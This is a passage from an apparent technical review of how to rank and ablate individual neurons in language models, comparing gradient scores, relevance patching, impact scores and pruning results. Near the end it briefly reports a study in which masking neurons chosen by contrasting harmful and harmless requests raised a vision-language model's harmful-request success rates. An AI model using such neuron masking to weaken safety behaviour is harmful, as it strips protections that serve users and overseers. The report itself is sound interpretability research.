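They use the curvature term instead, without the Fisher approximation. Computing ½ δᵀHδ for one component, where δ is the change in its activation, takes one forward and two backward passes and doesn't require forming H. They divide the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example above, the score is about 4, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. Adding the curvature term once barely improves that estimate, but splitting the change into smaller steps works much better. With five steps, the method reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

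Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, which is much easier to compute than the curvature of the whole network, could not predict the error. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, the correlation between the two was 0.04, and a correction based on the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%.

This result helps explain where the errors come from, but the correction makes less sense for ablating single neurons because it takes three passes per component, whereas ablating the component takes one and has no approximation error.

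### When two effects cancel

Kramár and colleagues found another way the gradient can miss an important neuron. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to a logit directly, and later layers subtract 0.8 in response, so its total effect is 0.2. If the gradient overstates the later layers' response by a quarter, it estimates that response as −1, and the neuron appears to have no effect. Neurons whose effects later layers counteract, like the ones Ahmad and colleagues studied, are especially likely to be missed this way.

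Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the opposing effect disrupts the cancellation. The method takes as many backward passes as the model has layers, far fewer than one per neuron. In Pythia-12B, it moved several neurons from far down the ranking to near their true place. Two of the most striking had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. A third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain its low initial ranking.

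### Relevance patching

RelP, short for relevance patching, leaves the forward pass alone and changes the rules of the backward pass. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the rules from an older method for explaining which inputs a network relied on. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach at about the same time and were the first to apply it to single feed-forward neurons. For a model like Llama, it makes four changes:

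- The backward pass treats the normalisation scale as a constant. Normally, doubling the whole residual vector leaves the normalised vector the same, so the first-order estimates for all the terms in the vector must add up to zero. With a fixed scale they add up to the quantity they are supposed to explain.
- It treats the sigmoid inside SiLU as a constant. At z = −1.28, SiLU is at its lowest point, −0.28, and has a slope of zero, so the ordinary gradient gives no credit to anything that produced that value. With the sigmoid fixed at 0.22, the credit is −1.28 × 0.22, which is the full −0.28.
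- It treats attention weights as constants, so credit passes only through the vectors that a head moves and never through its choice of where to look.
- Where the model multiplies two computed numbers, as in a gated layer, it halves the gradient. For 3 × 4 = 12, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 12 twice, for a total of 24. Halving restores the correct total.

The score is then (r − u_k) times this modified gradient, or the negative of that product. Computing it still takes one backward pass.

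These rules are designed to make the credit add up correctly, not to predict what an ablation would do. Suppose a later neuron's SiLU has an input of −2, made up of +1 from our neuron and −3 from everything else. Removing our neuron changes the input to −3 and the output from −0.238 to −0.142, so our neuron contributed −0.096. The ordinary gradient gives −0.091, which is close, but RelP gives +0.119, which has the wrong sign.

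Freezing also hides some real effects. Because RelP holds the final normalisation scale fixed, it should assign almost no effect to entropy neurons in the last layer, although ablating them has a measurable effect. Similarly, it should miss a neuron that acts mainly by changing where a later head attends.

Despite this, RelP's estimates have matched real interventions much more closely than the ordinary gradient's. Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John, with the names swapped. For the outputs of whole feed-forward layers in GPT-2 large, the correlation with actual patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention layers. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar modified gradient to choose which individual neurons to intervene on, for the same reason.

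### The test on subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested the estimates on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next verb should be "have", not "has". Their readout, m, was the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, took the k neurons with the highest scores as the circuit, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

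The test has two parts. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit works alone, with every other neuron ablated. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is ablated:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m intact − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m intact − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means all neurons are ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, suppose m is 5 in the intact model and 1 with all neurons ablated. If m is 4.8 with only the circuit and 1.4 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.1.

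In each case, the researchers mean-ablated the neurons in the original model. The modified backward pass affected only which neurons they chose, so its errors can't make a bad circuit look good.

RelP with one backward pass found better circuits than integrated gradients with ten. With about 200 neurons, both measures were nearly perfect. RelP also did better when the researchers scored neurons against a baseline of zero instead of using paired sentences. This makes it usable on ordinary text, which rarely comes in matched pairs.

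The test evaluates the set as a whole, so it doesn't show that each neuron's score is accurate. A method could underestimate every effect by half and still choose the right 200. The circuits also contain only feed-forward neurons, so the result shows only that 200 of these neurons are enough when the attention layers are intact.

Arora and colleagues provide some evidence on single neurons from a separate task, in which they asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. They took the highest-scoring neuron from a group associated with capitals and multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2. Scaling this one neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most examples.

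In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared gradient scores with simpler ones on Llama-3.1-8B. They took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each of about a million prompts, and grouped neurons that often appeared together. They then used zero ablation to count the prompts for which some group was necessary and sufficient within at least one layer.

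| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × norm of write vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Control with neurons shuffled between groups | 2.91% |

The first score is the absolute value of the ordinary first-order estimate of ablation's effect on the log-probability of the model's top prediction. Replacing that log-probability with the margin between the top two predictions lowered the figure to 8.74%, so avoiding the saturation of the log-probability did not help here. The comparison is indirect, because a score could fail by choosing neurons that matter individually but don't form groups. But the first score did much better than the two scores that don't use gradients, neither of which beat the shuffled control.

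The same score also agreed with a different method. Earlier researchers had looked for directions in layer 18 that controlled the answer, and so identified 28 neurons that carry out addition. Shilov and colleagues found that, on numerical addition, the 40 neurons with the highest gradient scores of the layer's 14,336 included 17 of those 28. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 neurons that the earlier method had found.

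### The dispute over sparsity

Arora and colleagues conclude that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to split a model's activations into more interpretable parts. In earlier work on Pythia-70M, however, Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's subject-verb agreement, whereas about 100 autoencoder features explained most of it. Arora and colleagues attribute results like this to the choice of unit, because earlier comparisons used coordinates of the layer's output instead of its hidden activations.

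*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) calls it "unsettled" whether neurons are an adequate basis, and cites research by Ameisen and colleagues (2025) in which neurons did worse than learned features on measures of interpretability. Arora and colleagues had already objected that this comparison selected neurons by their activations and not by gradient attribution. This objection is serious because activation scores did so badly in the comparison by Shilov and colleagues.

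Oskin's main argument is that the number of neurons a behaviour appears to use depends on the rule for counting them. Suppose two neurons add 5 and 4 to a logit, 100 others add 0.5 each, and another 100 subtract 0.5 each. The net total is 9, and the first two neurons are enough to reach 90% of it. But the positive contributions alone total 59, and reaching 90% of that takes 91 neurons. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and counted neurons and attention channels together, 46,080 components in all. For the median prediction, it took 53 components to reach 90% of the net total, 11,974 to reach 90% of the positive total, and 23,971 to reach 90% of the total of absolute values.

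Since any of these counts could be misleading, Oskin also removed components and reran the model. In the median case, removing the top 13 components changed the prediction, while removing 13 at random rarely did. Keeping just 8 components at the position of the prediction and zeroing the rest there was enough to produce the right token.

Oskin contrasts this with Arora and colleagues' work, saying that they chose neurons by a threshold and validated them by steering, without a random control. That is a fair description of their study of state capitals, but for subject-verb agreement they ablated both the circuit and everything outside it. The two studies' component counts also measure different things. Oskin's 8 components are enough for one prediction at one position, with the rest of the text processed normally, while Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons have to work for many sentences and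 at every position. Both studies support the view that a few components can carry a prediction, but neither shows that only those components could. When Oskin repeated the search from a different starting point, about a fifth of the pairs of successful sets had no components in common.

### What the estimates leave out

A first-order estimate for a group of neurons is the sum of the estimates for its members. The true effect also depends on how the neurons interact, through a term δ_i H_ij δ_j for every pair. Zhang and Wang note that the number of passes needed to measure these terms grows with the square of the number of components. Sattarifard and colleagues, who remove half of each layer's neurons at once, therefore use their scores to rank neurons, not to predict the damage. Interactions can be strong even in small groups. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that are collectively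 essential for choosing words after "an", although removing any one of them does almost nothing.

The gradient also describes how later layers respond to a very small change, but an ablation may be large enough to make them respond differently. Oskin found that, because of self-repair, removing the top components lowered the logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their direct contributions. This comparison overstates the problem for gradient estimates, since direct contributions ignore later layers altogether. Ahmad and colleagues found that much of the later layers' response was roughly proportional to the change, and an ordinary gradient captures that part.

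Many researchers therefore use gradient scores only to choose which neurons to test. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) call RelP a "hypothesis generator" in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They used it to rank neurons in Pythia models by their estimated contribution to subject-verb agreement. They then mean-ablated the top neurons and, in a separate test, replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the matching sentence with the opposite grammatical number. Their final circuit for the 1-billion-parameter model had 18 neurons and one attention head.

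Checking the top of the list this way catches neurons whose scores are too high, but not important neurons whose scores are too low. To look for those, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-scoring neurons. If patching these subsets has little effect, the researchers can put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

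## Whether a large change in the layer means an important neuron

Many studies rank neurons by impact score, which is the length of the change in a layer's output when one of its neurons is removed. They treat this as a ranking of how important the neurons are to the whole model. This works only if longer changes tend to have larger effects on the model's predictions. The effect also depends on the direction of the change, which the score does not measure.

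### An upper limit on the effect

The first-order estimate of an ablation's effect on the loss is the product of the impact score, the length of the gradient g, and the cosine of the angle between g and the change in the output. A cosine can't be more than 1, so the estimate can't be more than the product of the first two factors. The table shows this limit for the earlier three-neuron layer, where g has a length of 0.5.

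| Neuron | Impact score | Upper limit | Cosine | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Neuron 2 has the highest limit but the smallest estimate, and neurons 1 and 3 have the same limit but different estimates. The score also doesn't depend on the sign of the effect. If the gradient pointed the opposite way, removing neurons 1 and 3 would lower the loss by 0.5 and 0.3, but their impact scores would stay the same.

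Most neurons in a real layer are probably far below their limits. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so if the gradient were unrelated to the write vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, a typical neuron would reach less than 2% of its limit. A neuron whose write vector lined up with the gradient could then matter many times more than another with the same impact.

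A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If a neuron's impact is close to zero, its first-order effect must be too, whatever its direction, whereas a high score only means that a large effect is possible. The effect of a real ablation can still exceed the limit, because the gradient may grow as we remove the neuron. In the earlier example of a confident model, the first-order estimate was 0.02, but the loss actually rose by 2.12. A strict limit would require the largest gradient anywhere between the intact and the ablated state.

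Ignoring direction would do no harm if the gradient g pointed in a random direction at each token and was unrelated to the neuron's activation. The average of (u_k v_k · g)² over many tokens would then be the average of u_k², times ‖v_k‖², times a constant shared by the whole layer. The loss proxy is half of this average, so it would rank the neurons in the same order as the impact score. If the two orders differ, either the gradient tends to be larger along some directions than others, or its size and direction are related to the neuron's activation.

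Cherilyn and Safaai found that the relation between activation and gradient at the same token matters more in a larger model. A score based only on activations and weights can't capture this relation. They compared the exact loss proxy with a separated version that multiplies each neuron's average squared activation by its average squared gradient. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of neurons accounted for 40.2% of the total under the exact proxy and 38.3% under the separated version. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 61.4% and 32.1%.

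### How well the rankings agree

Cherilyn and Safaai also compared the loss proxy with simpler scores in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The loss proxy's median rank correlation across layers was 0.32 with average squared activation and −0.003 with the norm of the write vector. So neurons with larger activations tend to have somewhat higher loss proxies, but the norm of the write vector alone does not help predict them.

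The two rankings agree less at the top than the first correlation might suggest. The top 1% of neurons by loss proxy and the top 1% by activation shared only about 5.4% of the neurons in the two sets combined. In a layer where each set has 143 neurons, that is about 15 shared neurons, compared with one or two by chance. In the same model, the overlap was 2.8% for the top 0.1% and 9.9% for the top 5%. In the larger, 70-billion-parameter model, the overlap for the top 1% was 8.4%.

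These figures are for the two factors of the impact score separately, and their product could correlate with the loss proxy more strongly than either. Arbitrary differences in scale between the neurons of a gated layer weaken the separate correlations, but they don't affect the product or the loss proxy. But if we treat the two figures as ordinary correlations between logarithms, the product can correlate with the loss proxy at more than 0.32 only if large activations tend to go with short write vectors. For the correlation to reach 0.64, the product would have to vary only half as much between neurons as the activations do.

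The loss proxy is itself an estimate, so a score that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. Cherilyn and Safaai tested the proxy against actual ablations of single neurons, but mainly at the top of the ranking. Ablating neurons with high loss proxies increased the loss much more on average, and the proxy identified the neurons whose ablation raised the loss most more often than activation size did. They did not use a correlation over all neurons as their test, because the effects of single ablations are sparse and noisy. For most of the ranking, we therefore know how closely a score agrees with the proxy, but not which is more accurate.

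A direct test would compute both the exact impact score and the measured ablation effect for the same neurons, then report how well the two correlate. We found no study that does this for a language model. Sager and colleagues came closest, using a small addition network, but they compared only how evenly the two measures were spread over the neurons.

Other experiments on small networks suggest that the answer depends on training. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), which also studies modular arithmetic, the neurons fell into two groups by how periodic they were. The less periodic group had output weights with smaller norms, and ablating it barely reduced accuracy, so a small norm did identify unimportant neurons in that case.

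*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) compares the average size of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with its contribution to performance, calculated by a method from game theory. Without a penalty on large weights, the two were almost uncorrelated in a network of about 50 neurons, just enough for the task, but the correlation rose in larger networks. With a penalty, especially one on the sum of absolute weights, the correlation was high at every size. A penalty shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss, so the remaining large weights are more likely to matter. Language models usually train with weight decay, a milder penalty, but in Llama-3.1-8B this evidently wasn't enough to make the write vector's norm informative.

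### Removing the half with the lowest scores

Pruning tests a ranking of neurons by removing those with the lowest scores and measuring how much worse the model becomes. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means that the average loss is the same as if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/6 every time.

Cherilyn and Safaai removed half of the feed-forward neurons from two Llama models without retraining. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2. The middle column gives the share of the top 1% of neurons, ranked by a loss proxy, that each method removed.

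| Score used to rank neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | Top neurons removed (8B) | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 6.2 | 0% | 2.79 |
| Loss proxy | 55.8 | 0% | 10.71 |
| Activation size | 65.5 | 19.6% | 26.84 |
| Wanda, adapted to neurons | 989.2 | 24.3% | 15.43 |
| Weight magnitude | 9,790.2 | 41.7% | 123.48 |

In the smaller model, pruning by activation size did almost as well as pruning by the loss proxy, with a perplexity of 65.5 compared with 55.8. That is a difference of only 0.16 in average loss, while pruning by the loss proxy itself raised the loss by 2.2. Using more text to calculate the scores had a larger effect. The perplexity of a closely related version of the loss-proxy method fell from 79.3 with 32 text sequences to 55.7 with 64 and 48.4 with 128. In the larger model, however, activation size did much worse than the loss proxy.

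Activation size works well for pruning half the neurons in the smaller model, even though its top 1% overlaps little with the loss proxy's. Pruning half the neurons only requires a score to keep the important ones out of the bottom half. Activation size did this for about 80% of the loss proxy's top neurons, compared with about 50% for a random choice. This fits the upper-limit argument, which gives us more reason to trust low scores than high ones.

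The neurons in the top 1% by loss proxy do matter. When Cherilyn and Safaai forced the method to remove them first, while still removing half of all neurons in total, perplexity rose above 800,000. But the share of these neurons removed doesn't fully determine the damage. Two other methods in the same comparison each removed 22% of them, and their perplexities were 178 and 585.

Weight magnitude uses no activations, and it was only somewhat better than random pruning, which had a perplexity of 17,428 on the smaller model. Wanda scores a single weight by its absolute value times the norm of the activations it multiplies. For the weights in a neuron's write vector, those activations are the neuron's own, so the scores add up to ‖a_k‖ times the sum of the vector's absolute coordinates, which is very close to the impact score. But Cherilyn and Safaai also added the scores of the neuron's up and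 gate weights. Those scores depend on the size of the layer's inputs, so a neuron with large input weights can get a high total even if it is almost never active. Wanda's poor result on the smaller model is therefore weak evidence against the impact score.

Wanda's results also varied a great deal between models. On OLMo-2-7B, perplexity was 15.20 with Wanda and 15.43 with the loss proxy. On Mistral-7B, it was 352.0 with Wanda and 25.3 with a variant of the loss-proxy method. When Wanda was used as designed, to remove half of the individual feed-forward weights in Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose only from 6.2 to 9.3. A score can work well for choosing which weights to remove throughout a layer and still be a poor guide to which whole neurons to remove.

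Wanda-sp, another version of Wanda, is closer to the impact score. As *SEAP* (2025) describes it, Wanda-sp combines the scores in a group of weights by taking their norm instead of their sum. If the group is a neuron's write vector, the result is exactly ‖a_k‖ × ‖v_k‖. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, compared Wanda-sp with their own method, FLAP. LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 12.62 before pruning. Wanda-sp raised it to 22.12 at 20% pruning and 366.43 at 50%, while FLAP raised it to 14.62 and 31.80.

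FLAP multiplies the squared norm of the write vector by the variance of the activation instead of its average square. This is the squared impact score for mean ablation, so a neuron with a large but constant activation scores zero. FLAP can safely remove such a neuron because it adds the neuron's average contribution to the layer as a bias. FLAP works much better than Wanda-sp when both methods prune attention layers as well as feed-forward layers. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the score, because FLAP also adds the bias and chooses how much to prune from each layer.

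Cherilyn and Safaai found the opposite for FLAP. In their test, Llama-3.1-8B pruned with FLAP had a perplexity of 220,167, worse than giving equal probability to each of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. FLAP had removed 59.4% of the top neurons, more than random pruning would. One possible explanation is that their version deleted neurons with large, steady activations without adding the biases that would have replaced them.

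### Removing the neurons with the highest scores

In interpretability research, the top of the ranking usually matters more than the bottom. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Zeping Yu and Sophia Ananiadou directly compare the top neurons from different rankings. They used sentences that a model should complete with a particular fact, such as a capital or a colour, with 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence, they zeroed the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons together and measured the probability of the correct token, which they then averaged across sentences.

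| Score used to choose ten neurons | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Norm of write vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Activation size × norm of write vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation size ÷ rank of correct token | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Increase in log-probability of correct token | 3.4% | 9.2% |

The third score is the impact score at one token. Removing the ten neurons that scored highest on it made the correct answer slightly more likely in both models. The last two scores take direction into account. The fourth uses the correct token's rank when the neuron's write vector is projected onto the vocabulary. The fifth measures how much adding the neuron's contribution to the residual stream at its own layer would raise the log-probability of the correct token. Removing neurons chosen by the fifth score cut the correct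 token's probability by more than half.

The product does slightly better on Llama-7B by the study's other measures. Ablating the neurons chosen with it lowered the average log-probability of the correct token by 0.15, even though the token's average probability rose. This can happen because a logarithm gives more weight to sentences where the token becomes very unlikely. But ablating the neurons chosen with the direction-aware score lowered the log-probability by 1.67, about eleven times as much.

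This test favours scores that use the correct token, because it measures that token's probability. A neuron with a large impact may support a competing answer, or may do something unrelated to the fact in question. Yu and Ananiadou suggest the first explanation for neurons with large activations. The experiment counts against using the impact score to find neurons that promote a specific answer. High-impact neurons may still matter for other predictions, and because the experiment removes ten neurons at a time, it can't show how accurate the score is for each one.

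Kavuri and colleagues used the same product as a baseline. They zeroed ten neurons in GPT-2 large and measured the probability of the last token in hateful sentences. The probability averaged 98.7% when they chose the neurons by write-vector norm, 39.6% by the product and 0.7% by activation size alone. Including the norm therefore made the ranking worse at finding neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Their own method ranks neurons by how much each one changes the probabilities of chosen words, and zeroing the neurons it selected reduced the token's probability to about 0.0005%.

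The two studies seem to conflict, since selecting neurons by activation size found very damaging ones in one study but not in the other, even though both used the same model. The different starting probabilities may explain much of this. The sentences in the second study must have had almost certain endings, because removing the neurons with the longest write vectors left the probability at 98.7%. Almost any general disruption would lower a probability that high, whereas one that starts at 7.1% can easily move either way. The second study also tested only ten sentences, so its figures could change considerably with a different sample.

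Another study supports using activation size, but not weight norms, to identify important neurons. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for "keystone neurons", which have large activations on four very different kinds of prompt. They ranked units by average absolute activation and zeroed more and more of them until the model collapsed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 units reduced accuracy to zero on general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual problems and programming. Zeroing the same number of units with large parameter norms did much less damage.

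| Units zeroed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | Mathematics | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 11.78 |
| Random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 11.83 |
| Large parameter norm | 67.6% | 29.5% | 13.60 |
| Keystone | 0% | 0% | 522 |

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the keystone set had 1,077 units, zeroing the same number of high-norm units cut accuracy on mathematics from 74.8% to 10.8%, while zeroing the same number of random units cut it to 68.8%. But parameter norm is a property of the weights, so this control doesn't test the impact score. Ji and colleagues also count rows or columns of every weight matrix as neurons, including those in attention layers, so many of their units are not neurons in the sense used here. They enlarged the keystone set until the model failed, so the collapse is partly a result of how they chose the set, and the comparison with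 other sets of the same size is more informative.

Researchers can also use the product to find neurons for a particular function by comparing two kinds of text. Shi and colleagues selected neurons that ranked highly on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. In a Qwen vision-language model, masking these neurons raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 30.7% to 51.2% when the harm was mainly in the image, and from 19.6% to 58.4% when it was mainly in the text. Scores on general tasks were about the same as after masking random neurons. The selection found neurons that matter for safety, but Shi and colleagues compared it only with random neurons. Activation size alone, or a gradient score combined with the same contrast between texts, might have worked as well or better.

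### Massive and steady activations

Some neurons have large impact scores because of a few extreme activations. Cherilyn and Safaai cite Sun and colleagues (2024) on "massive activations", a few coordinates whose values are so large that they can act like built-in biases and create attention sinks, such as the one that often forms at the first token.

A feed-forward neuron can contribute to a massive activation by writing a very long vector at the first position. If its activation is 500 at the first of 512 tokens and zero at the rest, it has about the same impact score as a neuron with an activation of 22 at every token and a write vector of the same length.

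The first neuron may still be important, because removing it could change how attention works throughout the text, and an ordinary gradient might not predict this. Suppose the residual vector at the first position is (1000, 1), and the neuron supplies all of the 1000. After normalisation, the vector is about (1.414, 0.001). A small reduction in the neuron's contribution barely changes this, so the gradient predicts that removing the neuron would raise the second coordinate by only 0.0014. Removing it actually changes the normalised vector to (0, 1.414). A large norm can therefore help identify an important neuron that a first-order estimate misses, although the neuron may serve to maintain the attention sink and have nothing to do with the content of the text.

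Large activations can also vary little between inputs. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small Qwen model ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons, mostly by how much zeroing them weakened the model's preference for the right answer. Zeroing all 12 at the last token of the prompt reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect.

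The activations hardly varied between questions. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their mean on the other questions by only 0.12. An impact score measured from zero would therefore be about 20 times as large as one measured from the mean. A large score here would correctly predict that zeroing the neurons does damage, but it would not measure whether they help the model distinguish Paris from Stockholm.

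Not all steady neurons are this easy to replace. Ji and colleagues found that keystone neurons had large activations with little relative variation, but the model still collapsed when they fixed those activations at their averages. Cherilyn and Safaai also found that fixing the neurons ranked highest by their loss proxy at their means was very damaging, while fixing random neurons this way had a negligible effect.

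### The case for norm-based scores

Norm-based rankings depend less on the choice of text than loss-based rankings do. In Cherilyn and Safaai's comparison, the top 1% of neurons by activation overlapped about 3.7 times as much between different kinds of text as the top 1% by loss proxy. This stability is useful for anyone who wants one list of neurons for many purposes, but it doesn't make a score accurate. For example, the norm of a write vector never changes with the text, yet it had no correlation with the loss proxy.

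Cherilyn and Safaai also found that neurons with extreme activations worked well as a protected set. They excluded 1% of neurons in each layer from pruning and removed the others in order of increasing loss proxy. At 50% pruning, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-70B was 10.71 whether they protected the top neurons by loss proxy or by activation, although the two sets shared only 15.4% of their members. This is weak evidence that activation size can substitute for the loss proxy, because the test couldn't have shown much difference. No layer could lose more than 70% of its neurons, so the top 1% by loss proxy would have survived without protection. In the 8-billion-parameter model, protecting random neurons worked about as well, with a perplexity of 55.9 compared with 55.8.

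Sattarifard and colleagues provide better support. They also removed half of each layer's neurons, using one version of their method that ranked neurons by general activation size and another that ranked them by activation times gradient. The perplexities were 4.04 and 4.03 on Llama 3 8B, and 4.48 and 4.49 on Mistral 7B. Across ten models, the gradient version did better on seven and the activation version on three. The activation version had its largest advantage on a small Gemma 3n model, with a perplexity of 12.7 compared with 14.4.

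Both versions gave equal weight to a second ranking, based on activations in the current prompt, which makes their results more alike. The researchers also divided each token's activations by their norm before averaging them. This keeps a few tokens with massive activations from dominating the ranking, and other studies that use the impact score could do the same.

The impact score doesn't require a readout either. A gradient score applies only to the quantity whose gradient we took, so a neuron that matters for the next word may score zero for the difference between two chosen answers. A researcher with no particular behaviour in mind can reasonably start with a list of the neurons that write most to the residual stream. Skipping the gradients saves little computation, however. For Llama-3.1-8B on one A100 graphics processor, Cherilyn and Safaai needed about 8 minutes to collect activations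 alone and 15 minutes to collect both activations and gradients.

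## Single neurons, groups and measurement noise

Many of the ablation experiments described so far removed tens or thousands of neurons at once. This matters because a group's effect on the loss, unlike its effect on the layer's output, is not the sum of its members' effects. For most single neurons, the effect on the loss is also too small to distinguish from rounding error.

### Why effects on the loss don't add up

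When we remove several neurons from one layer, the change in the layer's output is exactly the vector sum of the changes from removing each one alone, because neurons in the same layer don't take input from each other. This isn't true of neurons in different layers. Removing a neuron in layer 3 changes the input to layer 10, where another neuron's activation might fall from 2 to 1.5. Removing that second neuron as well then subtracts less than removing it alone would.

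The loss is a curved function of the layer's output, so effects on the loss don't add even within a layer. If removing two neurons changes the output by Δ_1 and Δ_2, then to second order

effect of both ≈ effect of first + effect of second + Δ_1ᵀ H Δ_2

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The last term can be positive or negative, and it can be much larger than the other two.

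Two small examples show how much the sum can differ from the joint effect. Both involve neurons in the last layer, and we ignore the final normalisation so that each neuron adds a fixed amount to each logit.

In the first case, only two tokens are plausible, and the correct one leads by 10 logits. Each of two neurons contributes 6 to that lead. If we remove one, the lead is still 4 and the loss is only 0.02. If we remove both, the lead is −2 and the loss is 2.13.

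In the second example, the correct token has a logit of 4 and two wrong tokens, A and B, have logits of 0. One neuron adds 5 to A's logit and subtracts 5 from B's, and the other does the reverse. If we remove either neuron, the logit of one of the wrong tokens rises to 5. If we remove both, the logits don't change.

| Pair | Rise in loss without the first | Rise without the second | Sum | Rise without both |
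|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backing each other up | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.13 |
| Cancelling | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.55 | 0 |

Testing neurons one at a time would miss the first pair and exaggerate the importance of the second. We can detect the second pair from the layer's output, because its two contributions add up to zero. We can't identify the first pair this way, because its contributions reinforce each other, as do those of many pairs that don't act as backups. The backup effect arises because the loss is nearly flat when the model is confident. It doesn't depend on self-repair in later layers, since this example has none.

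### Four units that back each other up

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose removal makes a model collapse. They ranked units by how much adding random noise to the input changed their activations, then zeroed more and more of them in that order. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, four units were enough. They then tested every combination of the four.

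| Units zeroed | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.39 |

The last column is the logarithm of the perplexity ratio, which equals the change in loss. We need it to check whether the effects add. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so additive changes in loss multiply the perplexity. The four individual effects sum to 0.09, less than a hundredth of the joint effect.

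The pattern was less clear in the 3-billion-parameter version of the model. Zeroing all four critical units raised perplexity from 13.5 to 386,563, but zeroing one set of three was enough to more than double it, to 30.2.

These units are probably not hidden neurons. They belong to the layers' output matrices, and Qin and colleagues say that four units make up about 6 in 100 million of the smaller model's total, which implies about 62 million units. The model has only 131,072 hidden neurons. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how ablations combine than about hidden neurons.

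### Sharing out a joint effect

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a team earns among its members. Applied to neurons, it means removing them one at a time and recording how much each removal adds to the damage, then averaging over every possible order:

Shapley value of k = average over orders of (effect of removing k and all those before it − effect of removing only those before it)

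In any one order, these increments add up to the joint effect, so their averages across orders do too. For the pair that back each other up, the first removal causes 0.02 of damage and the second 2.11, so each neuron's average is 1.06. For the cancelling pair, the first removal causes 1.28 of damage and the second undoes it, so each neuron's average is zero.

For the smaller model, Qin and colleagues' results give the four units Shapley values of 2.87, 2.85, 2.85 and 2.82. Some units looked up to three times as important as others when measured alone, but these values divide the collapse almost equally among them. This doesn't show that the units act together, because four units that each raised the loss by 2.85 when removed, regardless of what else was missing, would get nearly the same scores. We need the results for the separate subsets to tell these cases apart.

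The other problem is the amount of computation, since exact values require a run for every subset of neurons, or 16 runs for four neurons and about 10^30 for 100. Researchers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but each order of 100 neurons still takes 100 runs.

### The measurement floor

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores each activation to only two or three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, the numbers it can represent are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 to 10 gives 10. Rounding may therefore erase the effect of a small ablation, or exaggerate it by moving some values to the next representable number. These errors spread through later layers and slightly change the loss.

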